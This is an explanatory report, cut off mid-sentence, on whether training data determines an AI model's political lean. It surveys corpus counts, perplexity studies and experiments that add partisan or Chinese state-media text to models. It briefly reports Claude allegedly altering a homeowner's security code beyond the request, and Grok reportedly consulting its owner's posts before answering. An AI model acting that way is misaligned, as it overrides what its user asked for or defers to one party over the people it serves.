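# Does training an AI on contested political topics decide its politics?

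## The claim that training text decides an AI's politics

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Each model learned from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. Some of that writing is about contested political topics, and many people believe this is where a model gets its politics. For example, if a model's training text on the climate is mostly mainstream climate science, and it tells a user that the government should ban petrol cars, they would say it gave that answer because of the climate science.

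Some early evidence seems to fit this claim. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded in January 2023 that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". But the finding alone doesn't show whether this orientation came from climate papers in the training text, the opinion columns alongside them, the people OpenAI paid to score ChatGPT's answers, or instructions OpenAI wrote for it.

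In the United States, the issue has become partisan. Michigan Public (2025) reported that President Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models when he signed an executive order in July 2025 on which AI systems the federal government may buy. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of pushing liberal ideology. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance told an audience in Alabama that the makers of nearly every powerful model are very secular and very progressive. Without accountability, he said, they will "embed their worldview into every search, every chat", according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

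Democrats fear the opposite, that the order will tilt chatbots to the right. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to six AI companies on the day Trump signed it. Many of them hold large federal contracts, Markey argued, so they now have a financial reason to stop their chatbots from producing speech that would upset the administration. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”* (2025), published the argument. There is little sign of such a tilt so far. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave political quizzes to chatbots from the autumn of 2025 and found that, of the five mainstream ones, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. And Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post test from June 2026, found that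 OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. (OpenAI said it could not reproduce this.)

### Four claims under one name

The claim that training text decides an AI's politics combines at least four separate claims, though people mostly argue about it as if it were one. Evidence for one of them is often not evidence for another.

The simplest version, the absorption claim, is that a model repeats whatever view is most common in its training text. Rozado (2025) gives a careful form of this claim in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute. Rozado thinks it conceivable that a model that has had only its general training is more likely to produce word sequences associated with the most frequent viewpoints. That training includes Wikipedia, newspapers and academic papers, and journalists and academics in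 many Western countries lean left on average. But Rozado doubts that this fully explains the models' left lean. Those sources make up a minor part of the training text, judging by open models, whose training text outsiders can examine. Rozado leaves the cause of the lean open.

Brookings is more confident and says a left lean is unsurprising because Reddit and Wikipedia supply a plurality of training text. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, promotes it as "anti-woke", yet in the Post's test it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* applies the same reasoning to Grok, guessing that it learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs. If so, a model can pick up a political lean from its training text even when its developer doesn't want it to.

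Under the bolder spillover claim, training a model on one politically coloured subject affects its answers on everything else. Training on climate science, for example, would push a model to the left on abortion or income tax as well as on petrol cars. Politicians rarely state the claim this plainly. The nearest thing to an official statement of it is in Trump's order, which, as Michigan Public reported, describes diversity programmes and related ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI". The supposed threat is to reliable AI in general, not only to answers about diversity.

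Musk has said he hopes for something similar. In August 2026 he told staff at SpaceX, which had absorbed Grok's developer xAI, that the company would train Grok on its internal data, including their own contributions. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that he called them the AI's "parents". InternetUA's *Маск хоче навчати Grok на думках працівників SpaceX* (2026) reports that the system would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, and that Musk expects this to give future models good values. SpaceX has not said exactly which data it will use. Much of it is presumably about rockets, so Musk would be relying on values learned from engineering documents to carry over to other subjects.

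Vance and Sacks make a different accusation, the intent claim, which is that developers put the politics in on purpose. The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2026), gave this accusation official form in July 2026, when it sought comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, companies that distort their systems' outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers. Vance's evidence was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Even if that account is fully accurate, it doesn't show what caused Claude to do this.

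Critics on the left make the intent claim about Musk, and their case is better documented. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk publicly called the response idiotic and promised a fix by morning. According to Brookings, a new version of Grok answered the same question the next day with "sub-replacement fertility rates". Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, points out that the developer who got caught was the only one Vance thought might be innocent. Markey relies on weaker evidence, Grok's own statement that xAI had tried to train it to "appeal to the right". A chatbot predicts text about its training as it does about anything else, so such statements are poor evidence.

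After looking at Rozado's earlier experiments, the web magazine Mind Matters (2024) was confident that a developer can supply the preferred training material "and the chatbot will 'believe'" what the trainer intended. Grok's results are a reason for more caution. Musk's fix changed one answer overnight, but Grok still came out as an "establishment liberal" when the Brookings researchers gave it a Pew Research Center quiz. A political slant also doesn't prove that the developer intended it. Rozado points out that the people who score a model's answers may follow the norms of their own culture, or guess at what their employer wants. In University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Ceren Budak, who studies technology and political polarization, says that the decisions companies make while building a system shape its values, in ways that go beyond party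 politics.

The remaining argument, the contested-truth claim, is that training a model to give true answers is already political because somebody has to decide which answers are true. Climate sceptics say this about mainstream climate science. Schaul reports that many scholars hold a broader version, that even a middle position is a position and tends to help the stronger side. Free Press, a media-policy group, turns the argument against the government in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), complaining that the Trump administration would judge which outputs are "ideologically motivated".

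Markey (2025) rejects the claim, at least where the facts are clear. The letters to the companies call the belief that chatbots are "woke" erroneous and say that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives". No measurement of a chatbot will settle that dispute. An experiment can show how much a body of text moves a model's answers, but the two sides would have to agree on what is true before they could say whether the answers moved towards the truth or away from it.

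### How a model comes to express an opinion

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage can change how it would finish the sentence "A ban on new petrol cars would be ..."

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer's software feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. For a text of tokens w₁ to wₙ, pretraining increases the sum of log P(wₜ | w₁ ... wₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it.

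Suppose the example sentence occurs a hundred times in the training text, ending in "a good idea" seventy times and in "unfair" thirty times. (These numbers are invented.) A model that has learned its text well will give the two endings probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. This is a simple example of the absorption claim. The minority ending is still in the model, and if the words "From the newsletter of a drivers' club" come first, "unfair" may become the more likely ending, because it was usually the more common one after words like those in the training text. A chatbot's output can also favour the majority ending more than the training text did. A chatbot that draws its endings at random according to the probabilities will reproduce the 70 to 30 split, while one that always takes the most likely ending will say "a good idea" every time.

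Pretraining produces a base model. Rozado explains that base models tend not to follow instructions, and a question about petrol cars may produce more questions about petrol cars instead of an answer. Researchers get around this with few-shot prompting, which doesn't change the model. They put a few neutral questions and answers before the real question, so that the most likely continuation is an answer.

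The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Human contractors write questions with good answers, and the model learns to follow a question with that kind of answer. The examples can affect the sentence without mentioning cars or politics. If the contractors like to end on a recommendation, the model will probably write that a ban on new petrol cars would be a good idea. If they usually set out arguments, it will more likely write that a ban would be welcome to some people and costly for others. Developers can also choose examples for their political slant. Rozado did this to make two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, each named for the slant of the text used to fine-tune it.

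In preference tuning, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Suppose one answer calls the ban a good idea, the other calls it a heavy-handed way to cut emissions, and 60 of 100 raters choose the first. The developer can use such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores, so a 60 percent preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. The developer then trains the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. (A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves.) So a modest majority of raters is enough to push training steadily in one direction, even if no rater has a political aim.

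The system prompt comes last and involves no training. It is a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*. The company also wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that people who hold it would think the speaker shares it. Under instructions like these, the example sentence might continue "a contested step", followed by the case for each side. If the developer removes the instructions, the earlier ending may return, because they don't change the model itself.

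A chatbot may also look things up before it answers. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports the charge, which goes back to the AI researcher Simon Willison, that Grok checked Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. An opinion that a chatbot gets this way is not evidence about its training text.

### Facts, stances and values

The belief about climate science conflates factual claims, policy stances and values. "Petrol cars emit carbon dioxide, which warms the climate" is a factual claim. "The government should ban new petrol cars" is a policy stance. "Protecting future generations matters more than cheap driving today" expresses a value. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher whom Schaul interviewed, says that on most political questions people have to start from the facts and then add their values "on top of them".

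The ban does not follow from the science, because someone can accept all of climate science and still prefer a carbon tax, doubt that the electricity grid is ready, or think that the cost to rural drivers is too high. A model that has learned only the factual claims has no obvious reason to favour the ban. But training text seldom separates factual claims from policy recommendations. A campaign group's report or a newspaper editorial will give the warming figures and the recommendation on the same page, and a model that learns to predict such pages learns that the two go together. Only an experiment can show whether the science alone would have the same effect.

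In this report, a chatbot has a stance on a policy if it consistently supports or opposes it across many wordings of the question. Some chatbots are inconsistent even when the wording stays the same. When the Brookings researchers asked Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, 80 quiz questions three times each, its responses differed on 42.5 percent of the questions.

A model's political lean is the overall direction of its stances, and it only makes sense on a particular country's left-right scale. In the Post's test, the models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty. That answer is left-leaning in the United States, where a majority has supported the death penalty for decades, but in most of Europe it would hardly mark a speaker as left or right.

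Knowing a view is also different from voicing it. Here, a model knows a view if it can state the view and its main arguments on request, and voices the view if it presents it as its own answer. Neither word implies that the model has beliefs. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini gave arguments on both sides, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. The other models' training text contains so much history that it very likely included such arguments. Their later training probably taught them to leave those arguments out.

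Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Gemini refused every question on the Brookings quizzes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many of them, and sometimes picked an option but called the choice arbitrary. These refusals show what the developer wants the model to say, but they don't show which way it would lean if it answered.

### What "decide" would have to mean

Nobody disputes that training text has some influence. A model whose training text never included the words "petrol car" could not discuss banning petrol cars. The claim that training text decides a model's politics is much stronger, and evidence can count against it only if it rules out some possible results. Four tests make the claim precise enough to do that.

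If training text decides a model's politics, someone who reads the text beforehand should be able to predict which way the model's answers will move. If training on climate science moves a model towards supporting the ban, then training a copy of the same model on articles against the ban should move that copy towards opposing it. If both copies end up more in favour, the cause is probably something other than the views in the text.

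The effect should also grow with the share of the training text that takes a given side. If pro-ban articles make up one percent of the training text for one model and ten percent for another, the second model's answers should favor the ban more strongly or more often. The effect may level off at some point, since a model whose answers always favor the ban cannot favor it more often. But if a handful of articles has as much effect as a million, then what the model learned was not the majority view of the text.

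The spillover claim also requires reach, meaning an effect on subjects that the text never mentions. The absorption claim can hold without it, because a model might take its view of petrol cars from what it read about petrol cars, its view of abortion from what it read about abortion, and so on. To test for reach, an experimenter has to make sure that the added text leaves out the other subjects, which is hard because an article about a petrol ban easily drifts into taxes and the size of government.

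The hardest test of this claim is whether the effect of training text survives fine-tuning, preference tuning and the system prompt. If a few thousand examples chosen by the developer can reverse the effect of billions of pages, then the developer decides the AI's politics. Rozado compared six base models with twenty conversational ones and found that every base model scored as less biased than the least biased conversational model. Taken at face value, this means models acquire most of their political lean after pretraining. But Rozado warns that base models often produce incoherent text, which could make a real lean look smaller than it is.

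Arya shows how hard it is to tell from a finished product whether the political effects of training text persist. Gab says that it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", and Arya scored at the conservative end on the Brookings quizzes. Yet when the Post asked for short written answers some months later, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model in between, and the two tests used different questions. It is also possible that Gab's training changed Arya's quiz answers but left most of its prose as pretraining had made it. To find out, someone would have to train copies of one base model on different political text, put every copy through the same later training, and ask them all the same questions.

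## What the training text contains

To learn how much political writing real training text contains, and which way it leans, researchers have to go through the text and count. An experiment with copies of one model can't show this. Outsiders can't do the counting for ChatGPT or Claude because their developers disclose very little about their training text, so the counts come from open models.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues made the most detailed of these counts in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), and have since redone it with newer models. The latest version covers three families of fairly small models. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3 first on Dolma 3, a huge collection of mostly web pages, and then on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more carefully filtered collection. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, a web collection, and Pythia, a research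 model from 2023, on the Pile, a mixed collection. The institute also published the examples it used for OLMo 3's fine-tuning and preference tuning.

### Counting left and right

These collections are too large to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues drew random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the text and gives every document the same chance of selection. The program keeps the first N documents, then gives each later document, the kth, an N/k chance of replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. On an earlier edition of Dolma, 4.1 percent of a 100,000-document sample and 4.3 percent of a 200,000-document sample were classified as left-leaning, so chance variation between samples has little effect on the result, much less than the labels do.

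Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left, neutral or right in American terms. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary, the positions a document takes and what it leaves out. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the final label was the political one. If one chose left and the other right, the final label was Gemma's.

The Dolma 3 sample had 473,837 documents. The models labelled 18,196 of them left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. Together these make up 6 percent of the sample, and the rest is neutral. Most neutral documents have nothing to do with politics. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents from all their datasets by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python exercises and arithmetic problems. Only 658 documents fell into a group about government and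 elections.

In Dolma 3, 64 percent of the political documents lean left and 36 percent lean right. A model that reproduced that split when completing the petrol-car sentence would still give the right-leaning ending about one time in three. The other pretraining collections are similar, with between about 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

The later training sets are more lopsided. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to 1 in OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples and by about 4.5 to 1 in its preference-tuning examples. But political documents make up only about 2.5 percent of these sets on average, compared with 5.4 percent of the pretraining collections. Some of the left-leaning documents may not be political argument as usually understood. Two of the most common topics in the fine-tuning set have typical words that include "stereotypes",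 "harmful", "inclusive" and "respect", and one of them also has "request" and "assistant". These are probably examples of a chatbot declining to write something offensive. Whether such a refusal is left-leaning or just polite is itself a political question, and the classifier's label is only one answer to it.

### How far to trust the labels

Ceron and colleagues tested the two models on news articles from 94 popular American outlets, which human experts had already labelled. Qwen identified 73 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 51 percent of the left-leaning ones. Gemma identified 68 and 50 percent. Both often classified left-leaning articles as neutral, so the count probably understates the amount of left-leaning text. Correcting the Dolma 3 figures for Qwen's misses alone would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text from 1.77 to about 2.5.

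False alarms are a bigger worry, because so many of the documents are neutral. Qwen gave a political label to 10 percent of the neutral news articles. Its rate on Dolma 3 must have been lower, since the two models together gave political labels to only 6 percent of all documents there. A Python exercise is easier to recognise as neutral than a report from Congress. Yet even a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would mean that roughly a third of the "political" documents in the sample were neutral. The real rate is unknown, because when Ceron and colleagues tested the labels on documents from Dolma itself, the test set contained no neutral documents.

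As a cross-check, Ceron and colleagues looked at the documents' web addresses. Among political documents from the 94 outlets, the share from left-leaning outlets was 85 percent in Dolma 3, 86 percent in RefinedWeb and 80 percent in Dolmino 3. These figures support the direction of the imbalance, but the check was not fully independent because it covered only documents that the classifier had already called left or right. Also, 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79 percent, count as left-leaning, so a collection that took equally from every outlet would have given nearly the same result.

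The classifier models may also lean politically, since they too learned from web text. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of French headlines about two political parties, warns of circularity, in which a model that has absorbed a slant from the press may reproduce it when labelling the press. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) provides some evidence of such slants. Models in that study judged political statements more positively when the name of Austria's Greens or Social Democrats was attached than when no party was named, and more negatively when the name of either right-wing party was attached. Human coders in an earlier study had reacted only to the parties at the two ends of the political spectrum. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) notes that a good overall accuracy score can hide systematic errors of this kind.

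A left-leaning classifier might well label left-leaning articles as neutral, because its midpoint would be too far left. Both models made this error more than any other. But they would probably also make it if left-leaning newspapers write in a more restrained style, or if the instructions were flawed. The instructions listed "estate tax", the legal name of an American tax, as a left-leaning term. If the classifier does lean left in this way, the true imbalance is larger than the count indicates. A lean of the Austrian kind is harder to correct for, because it could affect whether the models classify a document as supporting or opposing a policy.

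### What the documents argue for

A left-leaning document need not support any particular policy, so Ceron and colleagues also had a model judge whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. They scored each policy as

stance score = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

which runs from −1, if every document with a position is against the policy, to +1, if every one is for it. Their counts for RefinedWeb give these scores:

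| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Tighter migration limits | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Spending restraint | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
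| Free-market economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

For environmental protection, the calculation is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59. Support is the left-leaning position in the first four rows and the right-leaning position in the last four, so RefinedWeb leans left on every issue, though only barely on migration. All the other datasets leaned the same way. The score doesn't depend on the amount of text. Ten documents, eight in favour and two against, would score 0.6, about the same as the 1,056 documents on the environment.

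The left lean on economics is the least certain of these results. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined C4, an older web collection used to train Google's T5 and PaLM models. The study used a language model, playing different political personas, to annotate text on 15 contested topics. It found a strong progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. The two studies used different collections, topics and labelling methods, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

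An earlier version of the study by Ceron and colleagues examined where the political documents in OLMo 2's training text came from and how their writers argued. The documents came mostly from blogs, although Brookings had pointed to Reddit and Wikipedia as the main sources of training text. Left-leaning documents came more often than right-leaning ones from established news outlets, above all the Guardian and HuffPost, while right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and from online communities such as FreeRepublic. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that governments can also affect the supply of training text through state-controlled media.

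On climate, the left-leaning documents stressed urgency and scientific authority and called for sweeping change, while the right-leaning ones stressed economic stability and doubts about rapid regulation. So in this text, appeals to climate science often appear alongside calls for left-leaning policy. The belief about climate training depends on that pairing, and the labels can't separate the science from the policy. A paper that measures warming and recommends nothing should count as neutral, which would put it in the 94 percent.

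### Do models follow their text?

Ceron and colleagues asked the models about the same eight policies. The answers mostly favoured environmental protection, a larger welfare state, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and opposed free-market policy, spending restraint and migration limits. Pythia was the only model that leaned towards migration limits, and it did so only slightly. Most of the models had hardly any stance on law and order.

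To compare text and models, the researchers used the Pearson correlation. If xᵢ is the text's stance score on issue i and yᵢ the model's, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Over seven pairs of a model and a dataset, the average was 0.88. Five of the seven pairs are stages of OLMo 3, whose correlations ran from 0.91 to 0.96. Falcon 2 had 0.88 and Pythia 0.66.

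Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight points, one for each policy. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.45 for eight policies. Falcon 2's r of 0.88 becomes a z of 1.38, with a 95 percent interval from 0.50 to 2.25, which converts back to an r between 0.46 and 0.98. With 32 policies, the same correlation would have had an interval from 0.77 to 0.94.

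Pythia's interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93, which includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual test. Ceron and colleagues attribute Pythia's result to the number of invalid answers it gave, a common problem with base models. Its correlation also depends much more on which issues are included than the other models' correlations do.

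A correlation of about 0.9 is good evidence that the text and the model lean the same way, but even one that high is weak evidence that the model has picked up the text's position issue by issue, as the absorption claim implies. Support is the left-leaning position on four of the policies and the right-leaning one on the other four, so a model that took the left-leaning side on all eight with equal force would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores in the table, higher than Falcon 2's. The correlation also doesn't measure how far the model leans, since r would be the same if every one of the model's stances were half as strong.

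A correlation also doesn't establish what caused the lean, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. The OLMo 3 base model already had the same pattern of stances before any fine-tuning or preference tuning, so its pretraining text must be responsible in some way. But that text includes Guardian columns, blog posts and climate papers, and the correlation doesn't show which of them mattered.

For the same reason, nobody can use these figures to predict what would happen if a developer deleted half of the left-leaning documents. That would require comparing models whose training text leans in different directions, but the four pretraining collections are nearly interchangeable. Their stance scores correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Because those two are so similar, Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile has to be above 0.8, even though its developers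 trained it on RefinedWeb.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, had this problem too, with a larger set of questions. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, and asked eight models 30 times each whether they agreed with the Court's side. They then searched five text collections for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5. For two versions of the first OLMo, the models' answers correlated with the ratings for Dolma, their training text, at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, that is solid evidence of a link, though a weaker one than 0.88 suggests. But the answers of most of the other models correlated with the Dolma ratings too, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training text is secret. Llama 3 70B was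 also one of the eight models tested, so any slant it has could affect both the ratings and its own answers.

Xu and colleagues also compared the models with a survey of Americans on the same cases, and found no significant match for most models. One reason is that the people who write about a subject are not a random sample of the public. In the survey, 79 percent of respondents sided with the Court in allowing execution by lethal injection. Dolma's documents on that case averaged 2.25 out of 5, which puts them on the opposing side. People who write about lethal injection often do so because they object to it. A model that reproduced the views in its training text could therefore be well to the left of the public on one question and to the right on another.

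A model won't necessarily favor whatever appears most often in its training text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) measured which news sources models prefer, then counted how often each source's name appears together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in large public text collections. The models' actual training text is private, but these collections probably overlap with it. The counts did not match the models' rankings.

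### How surprising models find party texts

A different method avoids both the classifier and the questionnaire. Researchers can give a model the words of real parties and see how well it predicts them. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text t of L tokens, to which the model gives the probability P(t), it is

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model predicted each token as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text.

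In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) applied this and related measures to five base models and a tuned version of each. They used party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament, in 37 languages altogether. Longer texts are easier to predict, so for the manifestos and national debates they matched the parties' texts by length.

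The models were worst at predicting the manifestos of far-right and nationalist parties. For ten languages, Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by how well each model predicted their manifestos, giving 4 points for first place and 0 for last. A model that predicted all five families equally well would average 2 points for each. Nationalist parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8 points, depending on the model, and social democrats between 3.0 and 3.3.

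The scores don't change steadily from left to right, however. Conservative parties scored between 2.4 and 3.1, mostly ahead of both the liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats. In the European Parliament, the models predicted the large centre-right group about as well as the large centre-left one, and did worse with the Greens, the liberals and the radical left. They predicted one Eurosceptic group on the right, Europe of Freedom and Democracy, almost as well as the two large groups. This looks more like an advantage for mainstream parties than for the left. That would make sense if text in the style of mainstream politicians is more common, but Lerner and Yvon couldn't check this because they had no access to the models' training text. Unusual vocabulary can also raise perplexity, whatever the speaker's politics.

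The base and tuned versions gave nearly identical results, with perplexities that correlated at 0.97 or higher across the party groups of the European Parliament. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the differences between parties come from pretraining and that later tuning hardly affects them. Their conclusion applies to how well a model predicts a party's language, which is more a measure of its familiarity with the party's views than of its tendency to express them. A developer could train a chatbot never to recommend a party's policies, and the chatbot could still predict that party's speeches as well as before.

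The differences matter in practice even for someone who never asks a chatbot for its opinion. Lerner and Yvon compared perplexity with the quality of the tuned models' translations and found that party groups whose speeches a model predicted less well tended to get worse translations from it.

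## Experiments that add political text to general training

The most direct way to learn how political training text affects a model is to change only that text. Ideally, a researcher would pretrain several copies of the model from scratch, each with different political text.

Nobody outside an AI company can add political text to the general training of a model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, because the training text is secret and the computing would cost too much. Even experiments on much smaller models are expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each run took about 20,000 hours of processing on H100s, a type of AI chip, which would take a single chip more than two years. Comparing left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral text in three different amounts would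 take nine runs.

Most researchers therefore take an existing model and continue its pretraining with some extra text. This costs far less, but the political text then comes after everything else the model has learned, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes it with other text.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment of this kind on two models from 2019: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They gathered six collections of similar size, three of news articles (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three of Reddit posts (from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums). They then trained a separate copy of each model on each collection.

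To measure the effect, Feng and colleagues used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives economic and social scores from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so they had it complete the sentence "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote short responses, which another model classified as agreeing or disagreeing.

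Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or 30 percent of the scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Feng and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa extreme by using more partisan text and training on it for more passes. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score never came close to either end.

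The political label on a collection did not always predict a model's politics after training. When Feng and colleagues split the collections at Trump's inauguration in January 2017, models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre. But RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than on the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that it had picked up anti-establishment feeling about the economy. If so, the model did reflect its training text, and "right-leaning" was too crude a label for that text.

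Neither model was a chatbot, and neither was taught to answer questions after the political training. Feng and colleagues did train the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech, and small political differences remained. The copies trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black people, and those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people, but the gaps were under two percentage points. Later experiments used larger models, taught them to answer questions after the political training, and compared partisan text with other text on the same subjects.

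### State media in Chinese training text

Waight and colleagues did all of this in *Nature*, using text from the Chinese state instead of American partisans. Their evidence comes from six studies. They searched for state media in open training text (study 1) and tested whether commercial models had memorized it (study 2). They then added such text to a model's training data (study 3), looked for the resulting pattern in commercial models (study 4), checked for it with real users' questions (study 5) and extended the comparison to 37 other countries (study 6). Only study 3 changes what a model learns from, so only it can directly show cause and effect. The other five provide evidence on whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory.

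The state text consisted of about 530,000 articles that Chinese newspapers had published from government scripts and almost 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and carries officially approved news. Waight and colleagues call both kinds "state-coordinated".

For study 1, they compared these articles with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text. They counted every sequence of five words in each document and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts:

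similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are how many times sequence i occurs in each of the two documents. If each document has 500 different sequences, each occurring once, and they share 100 of them, the similarity is 100/500, or 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted any pair at or above 0.2 as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs between 0.2 and 0.3. They judged that in 86 and 95 percent of these pairs, respectively, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

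About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, at between 3 and 24 percent depending on the name, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the state's wording from pages that had copied it.

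In study 2, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on the state's text. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether the models produced a near copy of the rest. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The state phrases weren't easier to guess, since only 6 percent of their openings had a single possible ending in CulturaX, compared with 44 percent for the common phrases. So the models were very probably trained on the state's text. But a model can memorize a government's slogans without repeating them in its ordinary answers, and study 2 can't show whether these models repeat them.

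### Three kinds of Chinese text

Study 3 used Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023 that had seen very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of it on three sets of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- web documents from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated text removed.

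The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They then fine-tuned every version, including one with no added Chinese text, on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English.

Next came 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o served as the model grader, which means that it compared the models' answers. For each question it saw an answer from a model with added text and one from the model without it, and chose the one more favourable to China. Waight and colleagues report the result as a win rate:

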